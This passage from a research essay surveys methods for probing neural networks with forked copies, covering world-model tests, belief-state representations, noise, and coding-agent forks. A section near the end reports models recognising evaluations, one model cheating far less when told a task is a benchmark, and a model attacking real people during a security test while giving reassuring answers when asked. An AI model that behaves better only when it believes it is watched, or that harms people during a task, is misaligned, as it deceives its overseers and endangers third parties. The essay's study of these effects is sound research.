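| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two models completed at least 96% of trips legally when there were no detours. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

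The shortest-path models may score low because they did not learn which streets exist, or because they learned this but give legal, wasteful turns a probability below 0.01, the tests' cutoff for counting a turn as allowed. Their collapse under detours suggests that failure to learn the streets is a large part of the problem, but models trained only on efficient routes also saw few examples of recovering from bad ones. The random-walk model avoids this ambiguity because its training routes included wasteful turns. It still failed the compression test for half the states, yet it completed 97% of trips even when random detours replaced half its turns.

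Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 often accepted different further clues after each.

Random sequences may also make a model look better than it is. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and looked for sequences of legal moves that would lead a model to reply with an illegal one. Their strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 39% of games, while an opponent playing random legal moves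 did so in 11%. On ordinary test games, all the models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

These games began with ten moves from the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead began with 60 random moves, the stronger opponent's success rate rose to 86%. Their test needs no probability threshold, because a single illegal move shows that the model hasn't fully learned the rules. But it only reveals states in which the model's top choice is illegal, so it would miss two equivalent positions that the model treats differently if its top choice is legal in both.

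*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the taxi paper, looked at how models extrapolate from a small amount of new data. On Othello and a simple lattice task, the models tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal rather than the full state. Treating states as equivalent whenever their one-step probes agree would give roughly the same grouping.

### Different beliefs behind the same prediction

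*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an even starker example than the coin. A process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer knows this rule but not where in the cycle the sequence began, and sees two symbols.

If the last two symbols are 0 and 1, the next must be the random bit, so it is 0 with probability 0.5. If they are 1 and 0, the next symbol could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and the probability of 0 is again 0.5. Suppose the next symbol is 0. In the first case, that 0 was the random bit, so the following symbol is certainly 0. In the second, it was the fixed 0, so the following symbol is certainly 1. So two histories that give the same prediction for the next symbol can give opposite predictions once that symbol is known.

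Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such histories apart. They used a process that repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and used linear regression to look for these beliefs in its activations. Distances between the internal representations followed distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next predictions (R² = 0.31).

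The transformer's final layer lacked this information, which appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. The final layer needs only what determines the next symbol, so an experimenter who studied the network just before its output would miss the same information as one who used one-step probes.

A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible at every step must keep every distinction between histories that could matter later. The hidden state is its only record of the past, so if it merged two histories that call for different predictions ten steps later, the network would have to get at least one of those predictions wrong.

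A transformer can look back at earlier inputs, so it doesn't have to carry everything forward in a single state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that perfect next-token predictions don't guarantee that a transformer's final-layer state contains all the information it needs for the future. They prove that the state does contain this information if each new state can also be predicted from the previous state and the new token, and they train transformers to meet both conditions.

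Other later papers refine this account but do not test it by probing. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how attention alters the ideal updates. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the converse of the coin example, that two histories leading to nearby beliefs must give similar predictions for the whole future.

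Shai and colleagues' network kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't need, while the taxi networks lost distinctions that they should have kept. These results are compatible because the argument for keeping such distinctions applies only to optimal prediction. In the three-bit process, forgetting the first bit repeatedly causes errors within two symbols. A model trained on shortest paths is rarely penalized for merging two intersections if only an unusual detour would reveal the difference. Shai and colleagues also worked with processes of three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, far smaller than a map of Manhattan.

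### Simulating an ideal learner

Mikulik and colleagues, who found trained LSTMs almost indistinguishable from Bayes-optimal agents (see the first section), also tested whether the two keep track of the same things. They used a definition from computer science, in which one machine simulates another if a mapping $\varphi$ takes each state of the second to a state of the first such that the two machines produce the same outputs and move between corresponding states. If each can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

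Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per episode. In the prediction tasks, the agent had to predict coin flips, three-way outcomes, or values from normal or exponential distributions. The ideal agent's state is a short list of numbers, such as the counts of successes and failures for each arm, while the bandit networks' state had 512 numbers. The researchers reduced the network's state to as many principal components (the directions in which it varies most) as the ideal state has numbers. They then trained a small neural network as the mapping $\varphi$ and measured how well it predicted the other agent's states and outputs in 500 new episodes.

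Mapping from the network to the ideal agent worked well. For a bandit with yes-or-no rewards and uniformly distributed reward probabilities, the difference in reward under this mapping fell from 0.114 before training to 0.002 after. Mapping from the ideal agent to the network worked much less well. The difference rose from 0.045 to 0.104 on the same bandit, and barely changed on a bandit with normally distributed rewards, from 0.438 to 0.430.

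They suspect that the opposite mapping fails because the network stores more than it needs. The ideal predictor is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may be in two different states, and a mapping can't send one ideal state to both. The network may still behave the same way after either history. By the criterion above, its two states are equivalent if no future toss separates them, and giving forked copies the same further tosses could test this directly.

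Part of the failure may also come from the method. It runs the network from a mapped state by setting a few principal components and leaving all the others at their average values. This may produce a state that the network never reaches in a real episode.

One reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues objected that the neural network used for the mapping might be powerful enough to produce the match by itself. The researchers replied that they had limited it by first reducing the network's state to a few components, and that no mapping, however powerful, can send one state to two different places. They also added agents that could see only the last few steps, and these performed much worse when that window was short. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the paper's score.

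The point about two places answers the concern about a powerful mapping only in the direction that failed. In the successful direction the concern remains, because if a network stored its whole history, the mapping could do the counting. Untrained networks come close to this, since random weights tend to send each history to its own state. On the yes-or-no bandit, the error in predicting the ideal agent's state was already 0.036 before training and fell only to 0.023. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

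The output score in that direction adds little to a plain comparison of behaviour. If the mapping can recover the ideal state from the history, the score only compares the ideal agent's rewards with the network's. Before training, the score nearly matched the ordinary difference in reward. The score was 0.114 and the difference 0.109 on the yes-or-no bandit, and they were 0.419 and 0.415 on the normal one.

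Comparing behaviour over whole episodes is a stronger test than a single probe because it also tests how predictors respond to evidence. Two predictors that give the same probabilities at the start and after every possible sequence of tosses must learn in the same way. Twenty coin tosses have only about a million full sequences, so one could check them all. Mikulik and colleagues sampled 500 episodes, which still tests many responses that a single probe would miss. The bandit comparison is weaker because it used rewards instead of action probabilities.

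Another reviewer suggested that the failed mapping might reflect spurious patterns in the training tasks, which could make the networks behave differently on new tasks. Mikulik and colleagues then ran the networks for up to 1,000 steps, compared with 20 in training, and found that they did surprisingly well. The paper's meta-review raised a broader concern that tasks with known exact solutions may be fundamentally different from problems of real significance.

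Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used a less demanding test on a wider range of tasks. They measured how much information recurrent networks' hidden states shared with the ideal beliefs. During training, this rose for beliefs that mattered to the task and fell for the others. The fall suggests that networks gradually merge states that no future reward depends on. However, shared information alone doesn't show that a network updates its state as the ideal learner would.

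### Agents that also learn to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to two kinds of agent. Both had a recurrent network followed by a narrow layer, the bottleneck, whose output was used to choose actions. The standard agent learned only from rewards. In the other, the recurrent network and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chose actions learned from rewards.

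The experiments used six kinds of task, including bandits whose reward probabilities change over time and a game in which the agent must choose between two doors. One door hides a tiger and carries a penalty of 100, and the other hides a reward of 10. Before choosing, the agent can take a penalty of 1 to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is unreliable. In the hardest version, the tiger also moves.

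On most tasks, both agents earned close to the optimal reward, but mapping the ideal states to the bottleneck still worked better for the predictive agent. The rewards therefore did not reveal a difference in how the agents represented their evidence. Mapping the ideal states to the recurrent layers, which hold the actual memory, worked poorly in both agents. Learning to predict made the summary in the bottleneck compact, but the recurrent layers still seem to have contained more than the ideal state.

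The agents' rewards also differed on two of the harder tasks, the hardest tiger game and a variant of Wang and colleagues' task with an informative arm. A payout of 0.3 from that arm meant that arm 3 was the best. The standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the information consistently, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy.

Kuo and colleagues tested whether the hidden differences mattered on new tasks. They trained both agents on a moving-tiger game in which listening was right 70% of the time, then raised that to 80% for the test. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to optimal, while the standard agent's was −25.6. The predictive agent also adapted faster when the set of possible winning arms changed from arms 1–5 to arms 6–10.

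These two results fit the idea that agents with similar behaviour on familiar tasks can learn differently on unfamiliar ones. They don't show that the more compact bottleneck caused the improvement, because learning to predict may have changed other things about the agent. Removing a penalty that encouraged compactness worsened the match with the ideal states on most of the tasks tested, but that comparison didn't measure performance on new tasks.

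## When a copy's answer differs from what the network would have done

A probe can be wrong even about the next action. Its answer is reliable if the context could have arrived at that step, the copy matches the original exactly, and nothing about the probe marks it as a test. Rabinowitz's bandit task meets all three conditions, but mazes, chatbots and agents that work with files often don't.

### Places the agent could not have reached

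In the bandit, any of the five contexts could arrive at any step, so probing a copy with any of them is realistic. Rabinowitz's regression probes are also realistic, because they cover the same range of values as the training inputs.

In a maze, what the agent sees next depends on its last move. Suppose the maze is a five-by-five grid with no inner walls, every move succeeds, and the input gives the agent's current cell. If the agent is in row 3, column 1 at step 11 and moves right, it must be in row 3, column 2 at step 12. An experimenter who probes all 25 cells at step 12 therefore gives the copies 24 inputs that the network could not have received at that step.

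Two different kinds of network could solve this task equally well. A "reading" network takes its position from the input, while a "counting" network ignores that part of the input and adds up its own moves since the start. The two methods always agree in real episodes, so outer training doesn't favor either, but probing the two networks produces very different tables.

| Cell shown to the copy | Possible at step 12? | Reading network | Counting network | Counting network if it had walked there |
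|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 2 | yes | right | right | right |
| Row 3, column 4 | no | left | right | left |
| Row 1, column 3 | no | down | right | down |
| Row 5, column 3 | no | up | right | up |

The counting network would find the reward from any cell it had actually walked to, but in the full table of probes it appears not to have learned where the reward is. It moves right whatever cell the probe shows, because its hidden state still places it in row 3, column 2, and moving right brings the agent closer to the reward from only 10 of the 24 other cells. Comparing one probe with the original's real output catches programming errors but would miss this problem, because the comparison is possible only in the agent's actual cell, where the two outputs match.

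The experimenter can instead walk a copy to the cell of interest. To reach row 5, column 3, the program overrides the copy's choices with down, down and right, and feeds in those moves and the resulting views. The copy's next output is a realistic answer, but it is for step 15 and follows three more observations. The network might also rarely take such a walk by itself. If it moves down with probability 0.01 at each of the first two steps, it would make both moves once in 10,000 tries on average, so training would have given it little practice with histories like this one. Fang and Rajan's maze transformer is easier to probe because its record describes someone else's exploration, so the position in the query doesn't have to follow from the last move in the record.

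Randomness in the task helps. If one move in ten failed and left the agent where it was, the agent could be in either of two cells at step 12 instead of only one. A network that only counted its moves would also lose track of its position in real episodes, so outer training would push it towards using the view.

Statisticians who study cause and effect call the matching condition positivity. To compare treatments using medical records, they need every kind of patient to have had some chance of receiving each treatment:

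$$P(A = a \mid L = l) > 0$$

for every treatment $a$ and every kind of patient $l$ in the population. Suppose a hospital gives a drug only to patients under 60. Its records can't show what the drug does to a 70-year-old. A regression on those records will still produce a number for that patient by extending the trend from younger ones, and nothing in the records can confirm it.

In a forking experiment, the history corresponds to the patient and the context to the treatment, so the condition becomes $P(c_t = c \mid h_t) > 0$, where $h_t$ is everything that happened before the context arrived. In the bandit this probability is 1/5 for every context, and in the maze it is 1 for one cell and 0 for the others. The copy still produces an output for an impossible cell, much as the regression does for the 70-year-old, but here the network does the extrapolating. That output does reflect the weights,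 but it doesn't show what the network would do in the task.

Some violations are less obvious. Suppose the bandit's contexts came in blocks of ten steps, so only one context could occur in the middle of a block. A network that had learned this pattern might respond to any other context as if a new block had started. An experimenter with the task's program can calculate each context's probability at each step and mark the rows where it is zero.

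### Noise in the copies

The bandit network outputs probabilities, so one probe per context is enough. Chatbots usually return only sampled text, so two exact copies can give different answers by chance. If half of all answers to a question would be "yes", an estimate of that share from 100 answers has a standard error of five percentage points.

Giving both copies the same random numbers removes much of this noise from a comparison. Suppose a network chooses action 1 with probability 0.5 in context 1 and 0.6 in context 2. The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks action 1 if $u$ is below that probability. With separate draws, the two copies choose different actions half the time, mostly by luck, but with a shared draw they differ only when $u$ falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The variance of the difference drops from 0.49 to 0.09, so measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 takes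 900 pairs of copies instead of 4,900.

Even with a shared draw $u$, the action the network "would have" taken in a particular episode depends on how the program maps $u$ to actions. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. If the program assigns low values of $u$ to action 1 in both contexts, the copies always agree. If it assigns low values to action 1 in context 1 and to action 2 in context 2, they always disagree. Both mappings reproduce the network's probabilities exactly.

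Always taking the most likely answer also removes the sampling noise, but it hides near-ties. Even with this setting, language models on shared servers can return different text for the same input. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which traces most of the variation in output to server load rather than to the common explanation, the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the sums.

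Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. When the software did the sums the same way for every batch size, all the outputs matched, with an overhead of about 34%. Rounding errors barely change the probabilities in an effective policy. They matter more for generated text, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie between two words, and every later word depends on that choice.

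If an experimenter can't remove the noise, they can still measure it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 150 questions to examine how a model's confidence changes over a conversation. After each question, the model received four neutral requests to elaborate in the same conversation. As a control, it received the original question five times, each in a fresh conversation. The spread among those five answers can't come from earlier turns, so only variation beyond that spread counts as drift.

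### Memory outside the network

A coding agent keeps part of its memory in the files it edits, and copying the conversation doesn't copy those files. If the copy and the original share a folder, the copy may delete a file that the original needs at its next step. This disturbs the original even though its hidden state or conversation is intact.

Forking from a log after the session has ended creates the reverse problem. Suppose an agent discovers the cause of a bug at step 60 and writes it in a notes file. Later, the experimenter rebuilds the conversation up to step 40 and forks the agent there, but the files are still as they were at the end of the session. The copy opens the notes and finds the cause 20 steps before the original discovered it.

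The fork therefore needs the files as they were at that step, along with any running programs and databases. If the agent runs in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), the experimenter can save and restore all of these together. Websites and people are harder to copy. An email from the copy reaches a real person, and a shop may already have sold its last ticket to the original. The experimenter can substitute recorded replies, but there won't be any for requests the original never made. The experimenter can invent those replies, but they may look fake.

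Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, avoided most of these difficulties by keeping their probes short. They forked records of long coding sessions at several points, asked each copy one question and then discarded it. They note that asking a question in the session itself would alter the session's state, which includes files under edit and unfinished tool calls. In a separate test, they scored the arguments of the model's next tool call, which does not require carrying out the call.

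### The same question after every round

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to chatbots in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They tested whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt, the instruction that its operator places before the conversation. They had two copies of the same model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the message that one copy had received with a fixed question, and had that copy answer again. Everything before that message stayed the same, as in the bandit experiment.

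Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, each with a question and a short scoring program that gave a number from 0 to 1. For example, one prompt was "Always reply in French", its question was what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and its program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. The researchers averaged the scores from 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with randomly paired prompts. The scores fell significantly within the eight rounds of conversation. The chatbot also gradually took on its partner's instruction, which they measured by asking it the partner's question instead.

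The replies were randomly sampled, so the result depends on the average over many conversations, not on any single curve. The inserted questions were also unlikely in context. A partner who has been discussing celebrity culture could ask about tourism in London, but rarely would at that point. For some system prompts, Li and colleagues wrote questions to tempt the model to break the instruction, such as asking a chatbot told to be joyful about its most disappointing experience. The answers to these questions show how well the model follows the instruction under pressure after each round, not how often it would break the instruction in the original conversation.

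*ContextEcho* extended the method to much longer histories. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real coding sessions and used 25 questions on topics such as the model's identity, experiences and preferences. One question asked for its favourite programming language. A model tends to answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but may pick Python after a long coding session. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The researchers also asked the same questions after filler text with the same length and turn structure, to separate the effect of the session from that of length.

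The researchers tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps. On the five questions closest to coding, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was usually present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. In the full collection, the average drop for the main model tested was only 0.165 points. Different judges disagreed on the direction of that change but agreed on which models drifted more. The evidence is therefore stronger for the comparison between models than for the size of the effect.

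Claude wrote the assistant's side of the session that Ding and colleagues gave to all 23 models, so most of these forks started from a history their own network had not produced. A model from another company would almost certainly have written something else. As in the maze example, the network was forced along an unlikely path, this time for thousands of moves. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how the 23 models drift in their own sessions. They also found that shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the effect seems to come from real coding work in general and not from the particular history.

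Every question in *ContextEcho* also followed a line that began by marking a "context shift", with an instruction to set the coding aside. The same line came after the filler, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but no ordinary session would contain it. Small additions like this can matter. When Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder and a short example, totaling about 78 tokens, nearly every model went back to answering like an assistant. However, the reminder more or less supplied the answer by stating that the model has no aesthetic preferences.

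Other researchers score the answers without a judge or don't ask questions at all. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations between characters, uses fixed questions about a character's concerns, emotions and motivation. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the one for the character's answer before the conversation. Sampling alone will produce some distance, so this score should be compared with the distance between repeated answers from the same point in the conversation.

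*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks changes of character without inserting a question, using the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. In three open models, character drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy and generally stayed stable in coding conversations. This seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, but the models and conversation lengths differ, and a position along one direction in the activations isn't the same thing as an answer. Ding and colleagues tried to change their scores by shifting activations along one such direction and couldn't reproduce the effect.

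### When the question looks like a test

If an exact copy receives an input that the network could really have received, nothing in the copy's input or state shows that it is being probed. It can respond to the probe as a test only if the input, or the history before it, resembles a test. This is a practical concern with language models, which often recognise evaluations and sometimes behave differently in them.

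It is difficult to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches: asking the model, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and examining its activations. Asking and searching can give opposite trends. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6. When researchers asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of evaluations, down from 11.0%.

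A model may often recognise tests even if it rarely says so unprompted. Asking it can overstate how often it does, because the question changes the input and may prompt a recognition that wasn't there before. Unprompted remarks don't always become rarer in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes them significantly more often than earlier models did.

Activations can be read without asking the model an extra question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models. At the best layer, it ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a classifier can reach such a score by detecting differences in style between the two sets of prompts, even if the model doesn't treat one set as a test.

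To check such methods against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. With no system prompt, the symbol appeared in 90.8% of replies to a multiple-choice exam, 7.7% of replies to messages from real users, and none of the replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A system prompt that called the conversation an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

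The symbol probably misses some cases, because before this training the model had mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its HarmBench answers. Still, none of the activation-based methods Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. All the transcripts come from tests, so we can't tell from them how often the model mistakes real work for a test.

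Adding one line to a prompt measures the effect more directly. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the task tempted a model to cheat, and some runs began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the difference replicates, a probe that is openly labelled as a test could badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in ordinary use.

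A model can also behave worse than its answers suggest. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Putting that question to a forked copy would therefore have produced a reassuring answer, even though a copy that continued the task would have attacked.

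Experimental economists have long compared these two ways of finding out what someone would do. In a typical game, one person proposes how to split ten dollars and another accepts or rejects the offer. Under the direct-response method, the second person decides after seeing the actual offer. Under the strategy method, they state beforehand how they would respond to every possible offer, which fills the whole table from a single subject. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the two. Sixteen found no difference, and the others found one or gave mixed results. People were more likely to punish someone when responding to an actual choice, perhaps because anger is weaker when the offence is hypothetical. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* argues that the two methods are strategically equivalent if the payoffs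 under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the payoffs under the other, but this concerns incentives and not anger. Giving a language model a single list of hypothetical offers would be an example of the strategy method. Giving each forked copy one offer as if it were real also fills the whole table, but by direct response.

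## Whether the network holds the policy that the probe reveals

Even if every probe is realistic and every copy exact, so that each row of the table shows what the network would have done, it is still unclear whether anything inside the network corresponds to the table. The network might store the table and revise its entries. Or the table might only be the experimenter's summary of how the network responds, just as someone could fill in a multiplication table using a pocket calculator that doesn't contain one.

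One argument for a stored table is that rows can keep their preferences while they are unused. Context 5 may not come up for 20 steps, yet its row can still favour the right action afterwards. The hidden state is the network's only memory within an episode, so it must preserve that preference somehow. The ordinary single-layer network is also a precedent, because it stores its table in its weights.

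On the other hand, the original network never produces the whole table. At each step it computes only the row for the context it receives, and the other four rows come from forked copies given different contexts. A transformer could produce the same rows by rereading the transcript at every step, without keeping a running list of preferences.

### A second learning algorithm, or one fixed policy

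Wang and colleagues describe their trained network in a way that fits the first reading. They say the network's changing activity amounts to a reinforcement learning algorithm that "improves the agent's policy based on reward outcomes". But when they set out the formal problem, they write that after training "the agent's policy is fixed".

Both statements are true, because "policy" means two different things in them. The fixed policy is a rule $\Pi$ that takes the whole history of the episode as well as the current context. The policy that improves is the table for one step, which comes from filling in the history so far, $h_t$:

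$$\pi_t(a \mid c) = \Pi(a \mid h_t, c)$$

$\Pi$ is the same at step 1 and step 100. The table changes because $h_t$ has grown.

*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes the same kind of network in two ways. It first calls the network a freestanding learning algorithm that runs in the recurrent activations. It then says one can instead see an ordinary algorithm for a partially observable task, meaning a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the agent can't see which task it is in. Duan and colleagues instead say that the weights encode the fast algorithm and the activations store its current state.

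There is a good argument that the improvement is unsurprising. The best policy for an unfamiliar bandit must depend on past rewards, so any good policy that outer training finds will get better results as the episode goes on, even with the weights frozen. Similarly, an agent playing a ball game checks where the ball is before moving, and few people would say that it learns the ball's position by running a second algorithm. On this argument, improvement with frozen weights is evidence that training worked, but hardly any evidence about how the network improves.

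Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, turn the second description into a hypothesis about the network's parts. They propose that the LSTM is a state estimator, which maintains a belief about the current task, and that the layer after it is a fixed policy that maps beliefs to actions. If the task $i$ stays the same throughout the episode, their rule for updating the belief reduces to

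$$b_{t+1}(i) = \eta\, P(r_t \mid i, c_t, a_t)\, b_t(i)$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the five-context bandit, a reward for action 4 in context 2 multiplies the belief in every task where that action is correct by 0.8 and the belief in every other task by 0.2. Nothing in this description improves a policy. The belief changes, and the same policy layer responds to the new belief.

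### Three networks with the same table

The two descriptions don't predict different probe results. To see why, imagine three networks that play the five-context bandit.

The preference network stores 25 numbers, one for each action in each context, which all start at zero. After a reward, it adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to the number for the action it took in that context, and after a failure it subtracts the same amount. A softmax turns the five numbers for the current context into action probabilities. This looks like a learning algorithm revising a policy with a learning rate of about 1.39.

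The evidence network stores 50 counts, the numbers of rewards $s$ and failures $f$ for each action in each context. It computes the probability that each action is correct, using the formula for the ideal learner's beliefs in the section on the bandit experiment, and chooses each action with that probability. This looks like a belief with a fixed policy applied to it.

The transcript network stores a list of everything that has happened and counts through it again at every step. Rabinowitz's LSTMs had enough room for this in principle, since a record of 100 steps needs about 564 bits and their hidden state has 4,096.

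All three networks give identical tables after every history. The preference network's number for an action is $(s-f)\ln 4$, and softmax raises $e$ to that power, which gives $4^{s-f}$, the same quantity as in the belief formula. Longer probes can't distinguish the networks either, because all three respond in the same way to every possible sequence of inputs.

An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by changing the hidden state directly. Suppose that action 4 has earned one reward in context 2, so that each network gives it a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter adds 1.39 to the preference network's number for that action, the probability rises to 0.8 and stays there. A real reward would then raise it to 0.94, because the network updates the edited number just as it would one produced by rewards. The transcript network stores no such number. The experimenter could overwrite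 the row it has just computed, but at the next step the network would recount the transcript and return to 0.5.

The preference and evidence networks are harder to distinguish, and the difference between them is less interesting. Subtracting one of the evidence network's counts from the other gives the preference, up to a constant. The evidence network does store more information, since three rewards and three failures leave it in a different state from no attempts, while the preference network returns to zero. But if the extra information never affects an action, saying that one network holds a policy and the other holds beliefs is mostly a choice of words.

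That choice is more than a matter of wording in two situations. The first is when the state contains evidence that can't be determined from the table, as in the coin example, where two predictors give the same probability but differ in how fast they will change it. The second is when computing the table from the evidence takes a lot of work, so it matters whether the network stores the result or recomputes it at each step.

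### What wiping the memory showed

Alver and Precup tested their belief hypothesis by replacing an agent's memory with the identity of the task. Their first task was a bandit with two arms, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other always 0. An ordinary recurrent agent carried its hidden state through ten pulls. For a second agent, they reset the hidden state before every pull, so it could not carry over anything it had learned, and they included the task's identity in the input from the second pull on.

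Both agents picked a random arm first and the paying arm afterwards, for an average reward of 9.5, the most anyone can expect without knowing the arm beforehand. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched for the goal on the first run and went straight to it on the second. Alver and Precup conclude that the memory acts as a belief about the task.

The experiment shows that knowing the task is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the ordinary agent's memory takes that form, because the tasks are too simple to distinguish the alternatives. After one pull, "arm 1 is the one that pays", "pull arm 1" and "I pulled arm 1 and got a reward" are the same single bit of information, and any of them would earn 9.5. The mapping test by Mikulik and colleagues used richer tasks, but it couldn't rule out a stored history either.

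Alver and Precup also use their view to explain failures others had reported. One recurrent agent, trained to drive a simulated ant robot forwards, couldn't drive it backwards. They say this is expected because a state estimator can't form a correct belief about a task that was not in training. That may be right, but the rival description explains the failure just as well. Wang and colleagues stress that the learned algorithm fits the statistics of its training tasks, so it too should do badly on tasks of another kind.

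### Recognising a task and learning one

Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Some researchers use it only for changes to the weights, and others use it for any lasting change that improves performance. A third group distinguishes learning a task from identifying it among tasks the network can already do.

The bandit illustrates the third position. Suppose outer training had used only two of the 3,125 possible tasks, whose correct actions differ in every context. One reward in context 2 would then shift all five rows towards the right answers, including rows for contexts that hadn't yet come up in the episode. Most people would call this recognition. With all 3,125 tasks in training, the same reward changes only the row for context 2, and the network has to work out the other four rows separately. That looks much more like learning, although the update rule for the belief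 is the same in both cases. What changes is the information the rewards have to supply to identify the task, which rises from one bit to 11.6.

There is no obvious number of tasks at which recognition turns into learning. It seems more useful to drop the word "learning" and measure how many rows a single observation changes, how much evidence a row needs before it settles, and whether the network still improves on tasks outside its training. Forked copies can be used to measure all three, but they can't show where the changes are stored.

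### Players that ignore the screen

Some recurrent networks have learned policies that barely use their memory or that rely on it almost entirely. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found examples by converting trained networks into finite-state machines. They trained a small network to compress the hidden state into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the hidden state from that code. They did the same for the input features. They then inserted both compressors into the original network, so that everything it carried from step to step had to pass through a finite code. Finally, they listed the codes that occurred in play and merged those whose differences did not affect the actions.

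For the Atari game Pong, this gave a machine with as few as three states, one per action, that still got the perfect score of 21. Its next state depended only on the kind of screen, not on the previous state. The Bowling machine had between 24 and 33 states but only one kind of screen, so it played without using the picture, making an opening sequence of moves and then repeating a loop. The Freeway machine always moved up.

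Each of these would be clear from a set of probe tables. In the Pong machine, the table is the same at every step, so the hidden state doesn't change it. In the Bowling machine, all the rows are the same within a step, and they change together as the game goes on. The Bowling player is only counting, but an experimenter who looked only at how its table changed might think it was learning.

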